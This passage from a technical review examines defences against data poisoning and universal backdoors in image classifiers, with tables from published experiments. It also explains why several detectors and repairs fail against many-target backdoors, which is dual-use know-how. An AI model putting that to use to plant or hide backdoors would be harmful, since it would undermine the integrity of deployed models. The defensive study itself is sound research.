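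Backdoors with visible patches were harder to stop. The attacker put a 4-by-4-pixel patch, either random noise or a Firefox logo, on 5% of the training images. The table shows the results for different kinds of simulated poison. Clean accuracy and training time are from the runs with the noise trigger.

| Simulated poison | ASR, noise trigger | ASR, logo trigger | Clean accuracy | Training time |
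|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 91.8% | 17 min |
| Small noise patches | 29.8% | 66.1% | 92.0% | 20 min |
| Large noise patches | 33.9% | 54.5% | 88.9% | 20 min |
| Optimised patches | 62.7% | 79.9% | 91.8% | 368 min |
| Pieces of other images | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91.4% | 17 min |

Small noise patches more than halved ASR for the noise trigger but barely reduced it for the logo trigger. Patches cut from other training images worked equally well against both triggers, with almost no loss of accuracy or added training time. This version is the same as CutMix, an existing technique that pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. Optimising the patches took about 22 times as long as ordinary training and hardly helped.

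### The dispute over triggers

Geiping and colleagues present their method as a defence against poisoning and backdoors, and use ordinary adversarial training only for comparison. Schneider and colleagues, however, cite the paper as an example of a defence against adversarial examples, and argue that such defences are ineffective here because triggers are not adversarial perturbations. The four defences they tested include neither method.

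Schneider and colleagues' statement is too strong as a general claim about backdoors. Their argument has some support, since adversarial training with a budget of 12 brightness levels did nothing against Gao and colleagues' checkerboard, but training with displaced pixels nearly eliminated the same backdoor. Adversarial training can weaken a trigger that isn't an adversarial perturbation, as long as the changes made in training disrupt or resemble the trigger.

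They may still be right about universal backdoors. Geiping and colleagues attacked one target class at a time, and there seems to be no published test of their defence on a universal or all-to-X backdoor. Their patch attacks also added the patch only to images that already belonged to the target class, so every label was correct. A universal backdoor uses mislabelled images, in which only the trigger explains the label, and this probably makes the network more likely to learn the trigger. Even an attack success rate of 25% would be a poor result for the defence if the attacker can submit several images and needs only one to succeed.

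### Adapting simulated poison to many targets

Simulating many targets is the easier part. Geiping and colleagues already drew a separate small noise patch for every class and applied the patches to randomly chosen pairs of classes. Those patches were unrelated, whereas the triggers of a universal backdoor share 30 elements. A defender could imitate the shared elements by drawing a random set, composing a trigger for each class from it, and adding the triggers to images that keep their true labels. Every element would then appear with every class, so it would not help the network predict the label. The defender could redraw the elements regularly so that the network doesn't learn to ignore only one set.

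The defender can also mark far more images than the attacker. If he marks a tenth of ImageNet-1K in this way, the training set contains about 128,000 marked images with correct labels, compared with 2,000 from the attacker. But this helps only if the network responds similarly to the simulated elements and the real ones, and the logo results show that it may not. The simulated poison should therefore include several types of trigger, and a developer should measure ASR on a type not used in training.

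Gradient matching would need more adaptation. Geiping and colleagues used batches of 128 images, with about 96 in the poison group, and chose the most common label in that group as the wrong label. At least ten of the 96 images have that label when the dataset has ten classes, but with 1,000 classes usually only two would, which is too few to simulate much of an attack. A defender could draw each batch from only a dozen classes, but this might reduce accuracy.

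Training time for these methods isn't multiplied by the number of classes, but some of them are slow anyway. Training with gradient matching took 254 minutes on CIFAR-10, 16 times as long as ordinary training. At that ratio, Schneider and colleagues' 90 passes through ImageNet-1K would take as long as 1,440 ordinary passes. CutMix needs only an ordinary training run, so a developer should test it first.

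Displacing pixels would also be worth testing. Each square in the universal backdoor's corner grid is 8 pixels wide, or 3.6% of the width of a 224-pixel image. Each square in Gao and colleagues' checkerboard was one pixel wide, or 3.1% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image. Displacements scaled to the size of the image might therefore disrupt both patterns about equally. The loss of accuracy on clean images would remain a serious obstacle.

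### Gradient shaping

For each image, the training algorithm computes a gradient, a vector that describes how to change the weights to reduce the loss on that image. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be longer than those of clean ones and to point in different directions. They proposed limiting both differences without identifying the poisoned examples.

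To test this, Hong and colleagues used DP-SGD, a training algorithm designed to protect the privacy of training data. It clips each gradient, shortening it to a chosen limit *C* if it is longer, and adds random noise. They did not try to obtain a meaningful privacy guarantee, which usually requires much more noise.

The method worked reasonably well against a single poisoned example. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, clipping reduced the success of a targeted attack from 46.6% to 9.3%. With several poisoned examples, the attack succeeded at least 94.7% of the time at every clipping limit, although the attacker needed five or six on average instead of one. Each clipped gradient is short, but together they can still move the weights far enough for the attack to succeed. When enough noise was added to stop the attack, one model lost 75% of its accuracy and another lost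 61%.

If a universal backdoor uses 2,000 poisoned images in ImageNet-1K and training uses batches of 128, there is on average one poisoned image for every five batches, and fewer than 2% of batches contain more than one. Clipping would therefore limit almost every poisoned image separately. But over 90 passes, training uses poisoned images 180,000 times, always with the same 30 elements, and many small steps in similar directions can add up. Clipping also weakens the influence of unusual clean images, which could harm rare classes.

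Hong and colleagues used backdoor patches only to study gradients. Gradients from poisoned examples were larger at first, but the difference faded as the network learned the patch. Other researchers have tested DP-SGD as a defence against single-target backdoors, with poor results. In Gao and colleagues' tests, average ASR was still 75.5% on CIFAR-10 and 48.0% on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy was only 70.7% and 23.2% respectively. Geiping and colleagues found that DP-SGD reduced ASR for the noise patch to 50.2%, but ASR for the logo was 94.4%, higher than without a defence.

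### Voting among separately trained models

All the defences so far rest on experiments, so a new attack might defeat them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a mathematical guarantee instead:

1. Assign every training image to one of *k* groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that depends only on the image itself. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after division by *k*.
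2. Train a separate model on each group, with a procedure that always gives the same result for the same data.
3. Let the *k* models vote on each incoming image. If there is a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

Adding or removing a training image changes only one group and so affects at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to its closest rival, which reduces the gap between them by two. If *n*_c models vote for the winning class *c*, the prediction is certain to stay the same after up to

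*r* = ⌊(*n*_c − max_{c′ ≠ c}(*n*_c′ + [c′ < c])) / 2⌋

changes to the training set. The bracket [c′ < c] equals 1 if the rival has the lower class number and would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. If 35 of 50 models vote "stop" and 10 vote "speed limit", for example, *r* is 12. The defender can calculate this from a training set that may already be poisoned. The guarantee then means that the clean set would have led to the same prediction, provided that the two sets differ by at most *r* changes.

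The guarantee depends only on the votes for the winning class and its closest rival, however many classes the attacker targets. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also applies to images with triggers, so long as the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. It is conservative for universal backdoors, because it covers the case where all the poison is directed at one incoming image, while the attacker has to use the same poison for a thousand targets.

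The difficulty is that each model gets only a small share of the data. In the table of Levine and Feizi's results, the median guarantee is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still certain to be classified correctly. MNIST is a set of 60,000 handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
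| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Using more models can improve the guarantee only if the models remain accurate. This works for handwritten digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples, but on CIFAR-10 the guarantee shrinks as the number of models grows.

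### How far the guarantee could reach on ImageNet

Suppose an attacker adds 2,000 poisoned images to ImageNet-1K. The winning class then needs a lead of at least 4,000 votes, or 4,001 if the rival would win a tie. Even if every model votes for the same class, a defender needs more than 4,000 models to cover both cases. Each model would have about 320 training images for 1,000 classes, so most of the classes would be missing from its training set.

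No number of models trained from scratch could provide this guarantee. A model trained on no examples of a class will almost never vote for it. ImageNet-1K has about 1,280 images per class, so at most about 1,280 models can be trained on any given class, and the guarantee can't exceed about 640 changes. If the data were divided randomly among 4,000 models, only about 1,100 would get an image of the class, and the limit would be about 550. To reach that limit, nearly all of those 1,100 models would have to recognise the class, usually from a single photograph.

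Schneider and colleagues' attack is even harder to cover with a guarantee, because it alters clean images instead of adding new ones. Levine and Feizi count an altered image as two changes, one removal and one insertion, so a guarantee against 2,000 altered images would require more than 8,000 models with about 160 images each.

A different hash function could halve the number of groups that one altered image changes. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the method to data whose items depend on each other, and note that the choice of hash function can affect how many groups one poisoned item changes. If a dataset is published as a list of web addresses, a defender could assign each image to a group by hashing its address. An attacker who buys an expired domain can change the image but not its address in the list,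 so the altered image would stay in the same group and affect only one vote.

Voting may protect a model well beyond what the formula guarantees. The formula assumes that one poisoned image can change a model's vote in any way the attacker likes, but a universal backdoor works because a single network is trained on thousands of images in which the same elements recur. If a defender divided ImageNet-1K among ten models, each would be trained on about 200 of 2,000 poisoned images, and most classes would have no more than one in any group. The guarantee would cover at most five changes to the training data, yet the backdoor might fail in most of the models. It might also survive, because about 0.16% of the images in each group would still be poisoned. A developer can test whether it survives by training a few models on such groups. Each model would have only about 128 clean images per class,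 so clean accuracy would fall.

Dividing the data among the models keeps the total amount of training roughly the same, since each model trains only on its own share, but every incoming image has to go through all the models. This might be practical with ten models, but 4,000 would be far too slow for most uses.

### Improving the guarantee

Most of the loss comes from having so few images per model, so models that learn from fewer examples would help. In a second version of their method, Levine and Feizi let every model use features learned from the whole training set without its labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 89.0%, and the median guarantee covered 392 changed labels. But this version assumes that the images themselves are clean, which they are not in a universal backdoor attack. A defender could instead take the features from a network trained on a separate,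 trusted collection of images. This could make the votes more accurate, but the limit of 640 would remain if each model learned the classes only from its own images.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets better guarantees by using each training image in several models in a planned way. Further changes to the voting may gain little. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. A constant factor can still matter in practice, but this result is another reason to focus on how the individual models learn.

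*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) analyses the internals of each model to calculate how much poison it can withstand, instead of assuming that one bad example is enough to change its vote. In certain cases, ten models analysed this way had a stronger guarantee than 1,000 without the analysis. Using ten models would suit ImageNet much better, since each could train on a tenth of the data. So far the guarantee covers only changed labels, but a universal backdoor also requires changed images. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) addresses backdoors directly. To be useful against a universal backdoor, any such guarantee would have to cover about 2,000 altered images while leaving the model accurate on a thousand classes.

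## Working out which classes a backdoor targets

A defender who downloads a finished model has only the model and some clean images, so he cannot filter the training data or change the training run. He can try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change that makes the model assign many different images to the same class. A defender who trained the model can do the same, then inspect the training images of the classes he finds.

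### Neural Cleanse

The best-known method of this kind comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. A trigger gives any image a shortcut to the target class, so the smallest change that sends every image there can't be larger than the trigger. Reaching a class without a backdoor usually takes a much larger change. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a class *t* and search for the smallest trigger that sends clean images of all other classes to it. The trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives every pixel a colour, and a mask *m*, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. The altered image is *x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ, so a mask value of 1 replaces the pixel and 0 leaves it alone.
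2. Repeat the search for every class.
3. Compare the sizes of the masks and flag any class whose mask is unusually small.

The search in step 1 minimises

ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ|*m*|

over *m* and Δ, where *f* is the network, ℓ is the loss and |*m*| is the sum of the mask values. The first term rewards patterns that make the network answer *t*, and the second penalises large masks. The algorithm adjusts λ as it runs so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

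For step 3, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a class is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

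Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models, each with one target class. The highest index was above 3 in all six and below 2 in the matching clean models. Two of the backdoored models recognised 2,622 faces, so the method can find one target among thousands of classes, but it has difficulty when there are many targets.

### When there are no normal classes left

The table shows the index for four invented ten-class models. In each, a class with a backdoor needs a mask of about 20 pixels and a clean class needs about 100.

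| Attacked classes | Mask sizes | Median | MAD | Index of smallest mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105, 108 | 99.5 | 4 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 18, 19, 21, 22, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105 | 98 | 6 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105 | 60.5 | 40.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22, 22 | 20 | 1 | 1.35 |

Neural Cleanse's anomaly index works well when four of the ten classes are attacked but fails completely when five are. If seven or eight classes had backdoors, the clean classes would be the outliers because their masks are larger, but Neural Cleanse ignores unusually large masks. If all ten are attacked, every mask is tiny, so none is an outlier.

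Wang, Yao and colleagues explicitly assumed that most classes would be clean, because an attacker who planted many backdoors in one model would risk detection. A universal backdoor targets every class without measurably affecting clean accuracy, so that reasoning no longer holds.

Schneider and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on a universal backdoor. Its best result came with 2,000 poisoned images, where it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 80.1% to 70.1%. With 5,000 it lowered ASR by only 0.4 percentage points, and with 8,000 by 0.3. Neural Cleanse removes a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean images, some with the reconstructed trigger added. The reconstructed trigger probably contributed little even to the ten-point drop, because fine-tuning without any trigger lowered ASR almost as much. Schneider and colleagues describe the method as choosing the most suspicious candidate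 trigger and removing only that one, which would leave 999 targets untreated.

A developer could skip step 3 and treat all 1,000 reconstructed patterns as triggers. This would avoid comparing the classes, but the developer would still have to run the long search for each class, and would have to repair every model, including clean ones. Wang, Yao and colleagues consider false alarms fairly harmless for this purpose, since the flagged classes are unusually easy to reach anyway.

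### Expected Transferability

To find out whether a model has a backdoor at all, a defender needs a test of each class that doesn't depend on the other classes. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) developed one in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* for classifiers with only two classes, which are too few to compare, and extended it to classifiers with more classes.

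Suppose one finds the smallest change that makes a network assign a certain photograph to class *t*. In a clean network, this change depends on the details of that photograph and seldom works on another. If *t* has a backdoor, the search often finds something close to the trigger, which works on both. The Expected Transferability (ET) of *t* is the probability that a change found for one random image also works on a second. To estimate it, the defender does the following for each class *t*:

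1. Pool clean images from all the other classes.
2. Take one image and search for the smallest change that makes the network assign it to *t*.
3. Apply the change to the other images in the pool and note which of them also move to *t*. Search again from new random starting points until four rounds in a row add no image to the list.
4. Calculate the share of the other images on the list. ET is the average of this share over all images in the pool.
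5. Flag *t* if ET is above 1/2.

The threshold follows from a short calculation. For two random images, let *M* be the probability that the changes transfer in both directions, and *N* the probability that they transfer in neither. The remaining probability, 1 − *M* − *N*, covers transfer in one direction only. Neither image is special, so half of that belongs to each direction, and

ET = *M* + (1 − *M* − *N*)/2 = 1/2 + (*M* − *N*)/2

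ET is therefore above 1/2 exactly when transfer in both directions is more common than no transfer at all. The calculation uses no statistics from other classes, so the threshold is the same whether one class has a backdoor or all of them do. Unlike a threshold on mask size, this threshold also doesn't depend on image size.

The evidence that *N* is larger than *M* for a clean class is mainly experimental. In theory, a perfect search could miss the trigger even in a backdoored network, because it would find the smallest change for each image, which may be smaller than the trigger. ET works because practical searches are imperfect and tend to find the trigger instead. It is an open question whether they would also find a trigger as large as the universal backdoor's corner grid, which covers 1,920 pixels.

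Xiang, Miller and Kesidis trained 250 backdoored two-class models on pairs of classes from six image datasets. In 170 of these models, both classes were targets, leaving no clean class. Using 20 clean images per class, their method found every target in 239 of the 250 models. On 145 clean models, it raised no false alarms when searching for faint changes to the whole image and 14 when searching for patches. A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger would have to run both searches and accept the false alarms from each.

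They also tested datasets with more classes. The table gives the highest ET of any class in each model.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean model | 1 target | 2 targets | 3 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The highest value for any class was above the threshold of 1/2 in all nine backdoored models and below it in all three clean ones. This shows only that at least one class in each backdoored model exceeded the threshold. A defender who wants to remove three backdoors also needs to know whether the other two target classes did. The largest test had 100 classes, at most three of them targets.

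In a further experiment on ten five-class problems, ET detected every model with one or two targets and raised no false alarms. A method that compared classes by MAD detected six of the ten models with one target and only two of the ten with two. Two of five classes is a minority, so MAD can fail at a smaller share of target classes on real models than in the invented examples, where the sizes are clearly separated.

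### Using Expected Transferability on a universal backdoor

Each trigger of a universal backdoor is meant to work on images of any class, which is the case ET was designed for. If nearly every class is a target, a defender can test 20 randomly chosen classes instead of all 1,000. Several ET values above 1/2 would be strong evidence of a backdoor with many targets. This shortcut doesn't work for Neural Cleanse, because a random sample of attacked classes looks as uniform as the full set. To rule out a single-target backdoor, the defender would still have to test every class.

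The full test may also require a manageable amount of compute. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis suggest using a small random sample of images when there are many classes. With 20 images, five rounds of searching and 100 steps per search, testing 1,000 classes would take 10 million image evaluations, about as many as eight passes through ImageNet-1K. The number of steps is a guess, and searches for patches may need more.

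The main uncertainty is how weak a backdoor the method can detect. In the CIFAR-10 test, each attack used 540 poisoned images with the same label, 60 from each of the nine other classes. A universal backdoor can have only two per target class. With so few, the trigger may fail on some images, and the search may find ordinary weaknesses of the network first. A developer can check this by planting a universal backdoor with 2,000 poisoned images and plotting each class's ET against its ASR. A low ET would matter little for classes where the attack fails anyway.

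### When the target depends on the image's class

In an all-to-X attack, the same trigger might make a model classify cats as dogs and dogs as frogs. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that sends images of every class to "dog", but the attacker's trigger doesn't do that. Neural Cleanse still returns a pattern for each class, though that pattern may have little to do with the trigger. This is a separate reason for the failures that Wang and colleagues found, and it applies even if most classes are never targets.

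ET would probably fail as well. If the trigger sends a share *q* of the pooled images to *t*, a change that imitates the trigger transfers only when both images belong to that share. ET is then about *q*², so it exceeds 1/2 only if *q* is above 71%. If an attacker divides the classes equally between two targets, *q* is about one half and ET is about one quarter.

The defender can instead search for a separate pattern for each pair of source and target classes. The smallest pattern that turns cats into dogs may then be the trigger. But a small pattern can also do this in some clean networks, because the two classes are similar. In *UMD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) tried flagging models by pattern size alone, and this wrongly flagged all ten of their clean CIFAR-10 models.

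### UMD

UMD (Unsupervised Model Detection) solves this by testing whether a pattern found for one pair also works for others. A change that makes cats look like dogs shouldn't turn ships into lorries. The trigger of an all-to-X attack does both, if those are two of the attacker's pairs. The method has four steps:

1. For every pair (*s*, *t*), use clean images of class *s* to find the smallest pattern that sends 90% of them to *t*.
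2. Apply the pattern from each pair to the source images of every other pair. The transferability from pair *a* to pair *b* is the share of *b*'s source images that *a*'s pattern sends to *b*'s target.
3. Build a set of pairs with high transferability among themselves and low transferability to pairs outside. Start with the two pairs that have the highest transferability, add one pair at a time, and keep the best set. A source class can appear in it only once.
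4. Check whether the patterns in the set are unusually small compared with those outside.

UMD uses the reciprocal of each pattern's size *z*, so small patterns have high values. The score of the set is

*r* = (median of 1/*z* inside − median of 1/*z* outside) / (1.4826 × MAD of 1/*z* outside)

Calculating the MAD only from pairs outside the set prevents the suspected backdoor from distorting it. The threshold also depends on the number *N* of pairs outside:

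θ = Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/*N*))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The more clean values there are, the more extreme the largest one will be by chance. With ten classes, θ is about 3.2, and with 43 it is about 4.0.

Neural Cleanse uses a threshold of 2 regardless of the number of classes. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall that far below the median. On a face dataset with 1,283 people, this would mean 29 false alarms, and Wang, Yao and colleagues reported 23.

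Xiang, Xiong and Li tested UMD on 280 backdoored models, using 10 or 20 clean images per class. The table gives the percentage of models that each detector judged correctly. In the attacks on some of the classes, each source class had its own target.

| Dataset | Classes | Detector | Clean models | One target | Some classes attacked | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Neural Cleanse | 60 | 55 | 20–30 | 30 |
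| CIFAR-10 | 10 | UMD | 90 | 90 | 85–95 | 95 |
| GTSRB | 43 | Neural Cleanse | 90 | 85 | 25–35 | 35 |
| GTSRB | 43 | UMD | 90 | 95 | 80–90 | 100 |
| Imagenette | 10 | Neural Cleanse | 90 | 85 | 5–30 | 15 |
| Imagenette | 10 | UMD | 80 | 90 | 75–80 | 100 |

On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged clean models more often (40%) than models with several target classes (at most 30%). UMD also did better on average than K-Arm, the strongest competitor, even though Xiang, Xiong and Li chose K-Arm's threshold knowing which models were clean. UMD's false-alarm rate of 10% to 20% is a rough estimate because each dataset had only ten clean models.

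These attacks poisoned a large share of the training data. The all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10 used 3,000 poisoned images, or 6% of the training set. When Xiang, Xiong and Li halved that number, UMD still detected every model, but the share of the attacker's pairs it identified fell from 92% to 70%. They did not test rates as low as the 0.2% that Wang and colleagues used for their improved attacks.

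### Why UMD would struggle with a thousand triggers

UMD assumes one trigger, but Xiang, Xiong and Li tested a version for several triggers. They planted three separate single-target backdoors in each of ten CIFAR-10 models and repeated step 3 to build five sets of pairs. This identified 28 of the 30 triggers and wrongly flagged two other sets.

That result doesn't extend to a universal backdoor, because UMD still needs clean pairs for comparison. In an all-to-all attack on ten classes, only 10 of the 90 pairs belong to the backdoor, and the other 80 provide the clean comparison. A universal backdoor can send any class to any other, so all 90 pairs would belong to it. UMD could still build a set of pairs that share a target, but the patterns outside the set would be just as small as those inside, so it would fail for the same reason as Neural Cleanse.

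The number of class pairs is another obstacle. UMD took about 4.3 hours on one graphics card for the 90 pairs of Imagenette, whose images are the size usually used for ImageNet-1K. At that rate, the 999,000 pairs of ImageNet-1K would take more than five years. Xiang, Xiong and Li tested datasets with at most 43 classes.

For all-to-X attacks, a defender might avoid most of these searches by looking for one small pattern that changes the network's answer on as many images as possible, whatever the new answer is. The attacker's trigger does this for every source class. Some clean networks also have such patterns, so the defender would check which new answers each class gets. If nearly all lorries become ships and nearly all cats become dogs, a backdoor is more likely than if the new answers are scattered or mostly fall in one or two classes. This would take a few searches instead of 999,000,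 but it needs testing, particularly for false alarms.

### Triggers that are not fixed patterns

Each of these methods also depends on a search that can represent the trigger. Wang, Mei and colleagues note in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing searches assume a fixed pattern in the image, so they miss triggers such as a change of artistic style. Neural Cleanse searches for small masks, which is a problem even for some fixed patterns. The blended version of the universal backdoor covers the whole image at a strength of 0.2, which corresponds to a mask size of about 10,000 on a 224-by-224 image, compared with 1,920 for the corner grid.

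For more complicated triggers, Xiang, Xiong and Li searched inside the network for one vector that, when added to the output of an early layer, makes the network classify images of the source class as the target class. With this search, UMD detected 90% of models with blended triggers in each of four all-to-X settings on CIFAR-10. It detected only 60% of models with a clean-label backdoor. Such a vector can be enough for detection, but a defender can't paste it onto photographs for retraining as they could an image pattern.

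### From detection to removal

To remove the backdoor, the defender needs a reconstructed trigger for every target, or for every pair in an all-to-X attack. The defender can then add these triggers to clean images, keep the correct labels and fine-tune the model on them. Xiang, Xiong and Li did this for the all-to-X backdoors that UMD had detected on CIFAR-10. Average ASR fell to 11.2% or less in every setting, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.8 percentage points.

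ET alone isn't enough for this step because it finds a separate change for each image. The defender would then have to search jointly for one pattern per flagged class. UMD returns a list of pairs, but it can be incomplete. Among the all-to-all attacks it detected on Imagenette, UMD identified 65% of the pairs on average.

A reconstructed pattern can also work without being the attacker's trigger. Every pattern that Wang, Yao and colleagues reconstructed succeeded on more than 97.5% of images, but some were far smaller than the original triggers. For one face-recognition model, the original mask's size was 3,481, while the reconstructed mask's was 311 and it was in a different part of the image. The reconstructed pattern also activated the neurons most involved in the backdoor only about half as strongly as the original did. Training a model to ignore such a pattern might therefore leave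 the original trigger working. A developer who planted the backdoor for a test should measure ASR with the original trigger.

The defender may not have to find all thousand triggers of a universal backdoor, because they are combinations of the same 30 elements. Accurate reconstructions of a few hundred should vary in only about 30 independent directions. A standard method such as principal component analysis could recover these directions, and the defender could combine them into triggers for classes where the search had failed. The search's preference for small masks is again a weakness, because it leaves out any element that isn't needed to make the network predict a particular class. Pooling many classes might fill these gaps, since an element missing from one reconstruction may appear in another. If the triggers are unrelated, they share no elements, and the defender would have to reconstruct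 each one separately.

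## Removing the backdoor from a trained model

Reconstructing a trigger for each of a thousand target classes is slow, and the reconstructions may not match the real triggers. A defender can instead try to repair the model without identifying the classes the backdoor targets. Most such methods need only the trained model and some trusted clean images.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and distillation

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, or training the model further on the trusted images. None of these images contains a trigger, so responding to triggers no longer reduces the loss. Fine-tuning usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weights that only the backdoor uses should therefore shrink toward zero, while the training keeps restoring the others.

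Fine-Pruning deletes some of the filters in the network's last convolutional layer, then fine-tunes the rest of the network to recover accuracy. Each filter responds to one kind of feature anywhere in the image. To choose which filters to delete, the defender runs the trusted images through the network and finds the filters that respond least to them. This works if the backdoor has filters of its own that stay inactive until a trigger appears.

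Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the suspect model. The defender fine-tunes one copy, called the teacher, and then trains the other, called the student, on the trusted images. The student's loss is the usual one plus a penalty for differences between the two copies' attention maps. An attention map records how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image. The defender can calculate it by adding up the squared outputs of all the layer's filters at each position. The method assumes that fine-tuning has made the teacher less sensitive to triggers, so a student trained to match it will be too.

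### The test on a universal backdoor

Schneider and colleagues tried all three methods on ResNet-18 networks they trained on poisoned ImageNet-1K data, with the corner grid as the trigger. The defender had about 12,800 clean images and could lose at most two points of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning ran for up to 5,000 steps of 128 images, or about 50 passes through the clean images. For NAD, the limits were 1,000 steps for the teacher and 8,000 for the student. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, by number of poisoned images.

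| Repair | Universal, 2,000 | Universal, 5,000 | Universal, 8,000 | Unrelated triggers, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 70.3 | 94.5 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| Fine-Pruning | 73.5 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 99.9 |
| NAD | 73.9 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 99.9 |

With 2,000 poisoned images, the best of the three methods lowered the attack success rate by less than ten percentage points, and with 5,000 or more, none lowered it by more than one. The same methods largely failed against the invisible triggers of Lin and colleagues.

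The settings came from a 2023 study by Lukas and Kerschbaum, who had optimised them for removing a single-target BadNets backdoor from an ImageNet-1K model. Schneider and colleagues searched for fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning settings that would work better against a universal backdoor, but found no significant improvement. The accuracy limit mattered more, since the backdoor grew weaker as they allowed fine-tuning to lose more accuracy. A defender with more trusted images can also fine-tune more aggressively. In the experiment where complete removal required about 40% of the dataset, they doubled the learning rate.

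The Fine-Pruning result is weak evidence about pruning. Lukas and Kerschbaum's settings prune 10% of the filters, which reduced accuracy too much in Schneider and colleagues' experiment, so they cut the rate to 0.1%, the highest that kept the loss within the limit. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 filters, and 0.1% of that is about half a filter. At most one filter could have been pruned, so the test was practically another run of fine-tuning.

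NAD's teacher was a copy of the backdoored model, fine-tuned for 1,000 steps. Even 5,000 steps had left an ASR of 70.3% in the fine-tuning test, so the teacher probably still had most of the backdoor. If so, matching its attention maps could not remove much of it.

Fine-tuning took 9.8 points off the weakest backdoor and 0.2 off the strongest. Repair may therefore be more useful after a filter has removed most of the poisoned images and the defender has retrained the model. It is unclear how few poisoned images must remain for fine-tuning to remove the backdoor completely.

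### Why the backdoor survives

The triggers' shared features can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated triggers survived repair at least as well. Having many targets may not be the main obstacle either. Schneider and colleagues note that Lukas and Kerschbaum had already found that backdoored ImageNet-1K models resist existing defences.

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A et al., 2025) provides similar evidence from TinyImageNet, using backdoors with only one target. Fine-tuning still left attack success rates between 89% and 97%. NAD left them between 66% and 90% and reduced clean accuracy by 16 to 27 points.

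The trusted set is probably part of the problem. In Schneider and colleagues' test, it contained about 13 images per class, all from the training data, so the network had already learned from them. It also had no images that pair a trigger with the correct label, such as a lorry with the "beagle" grid labelled "lorry", which would train the network to ignore the trigger. Gentle fine-tuning therefore changes the network little, and more aggressive fine-tuning on so few images makes it overfit.

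Fine-Pruning also needs idle filters. A network with 512 filters has more than enough for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so many can be idle, but with 1,000 classes it may have hardly any to spare. This would explain why pruning 10% of the filters lowered accuracy too much on ImageNet-1K, but it is a conjecture, since nobody seems to have counted the idle filters in these models.

Another conjecture is that the way attackers build a universal backdoor's triggers makes the backdoor hard to remove by deleting filters. The attackers find the 30 directions in the stand-in classifier's representation space that best separate the classes. Each element of a class's trigger records whether that class lies above or below the average in one of these directions. For instance, if one direction separates furry animals from vehicles, a white square in a certain position might stand for fur. The victim's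 network may then process the square with the same filters it uses to recognise fur, and deleting those filters would damage ordinary classification. The trigger's effects may also spread over so many filters that no small group is responsible.

Neither idea has direct evidence. One could test both by comparing each filter's output for the same images with and without the triggers, then deleting filters one by one, starting with the largest difference. If ASR fell sharply after a few deletions while clean accuracy stayed high, the backdoor would have its own filters, and pruning would only need a better way to choose them. If ASR and clean accuracy fell together, pruning would be the wrong approach. The developer should repeat the experiment with unrelated triggers, which are not derived from class features.

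### Adversarial unlearning

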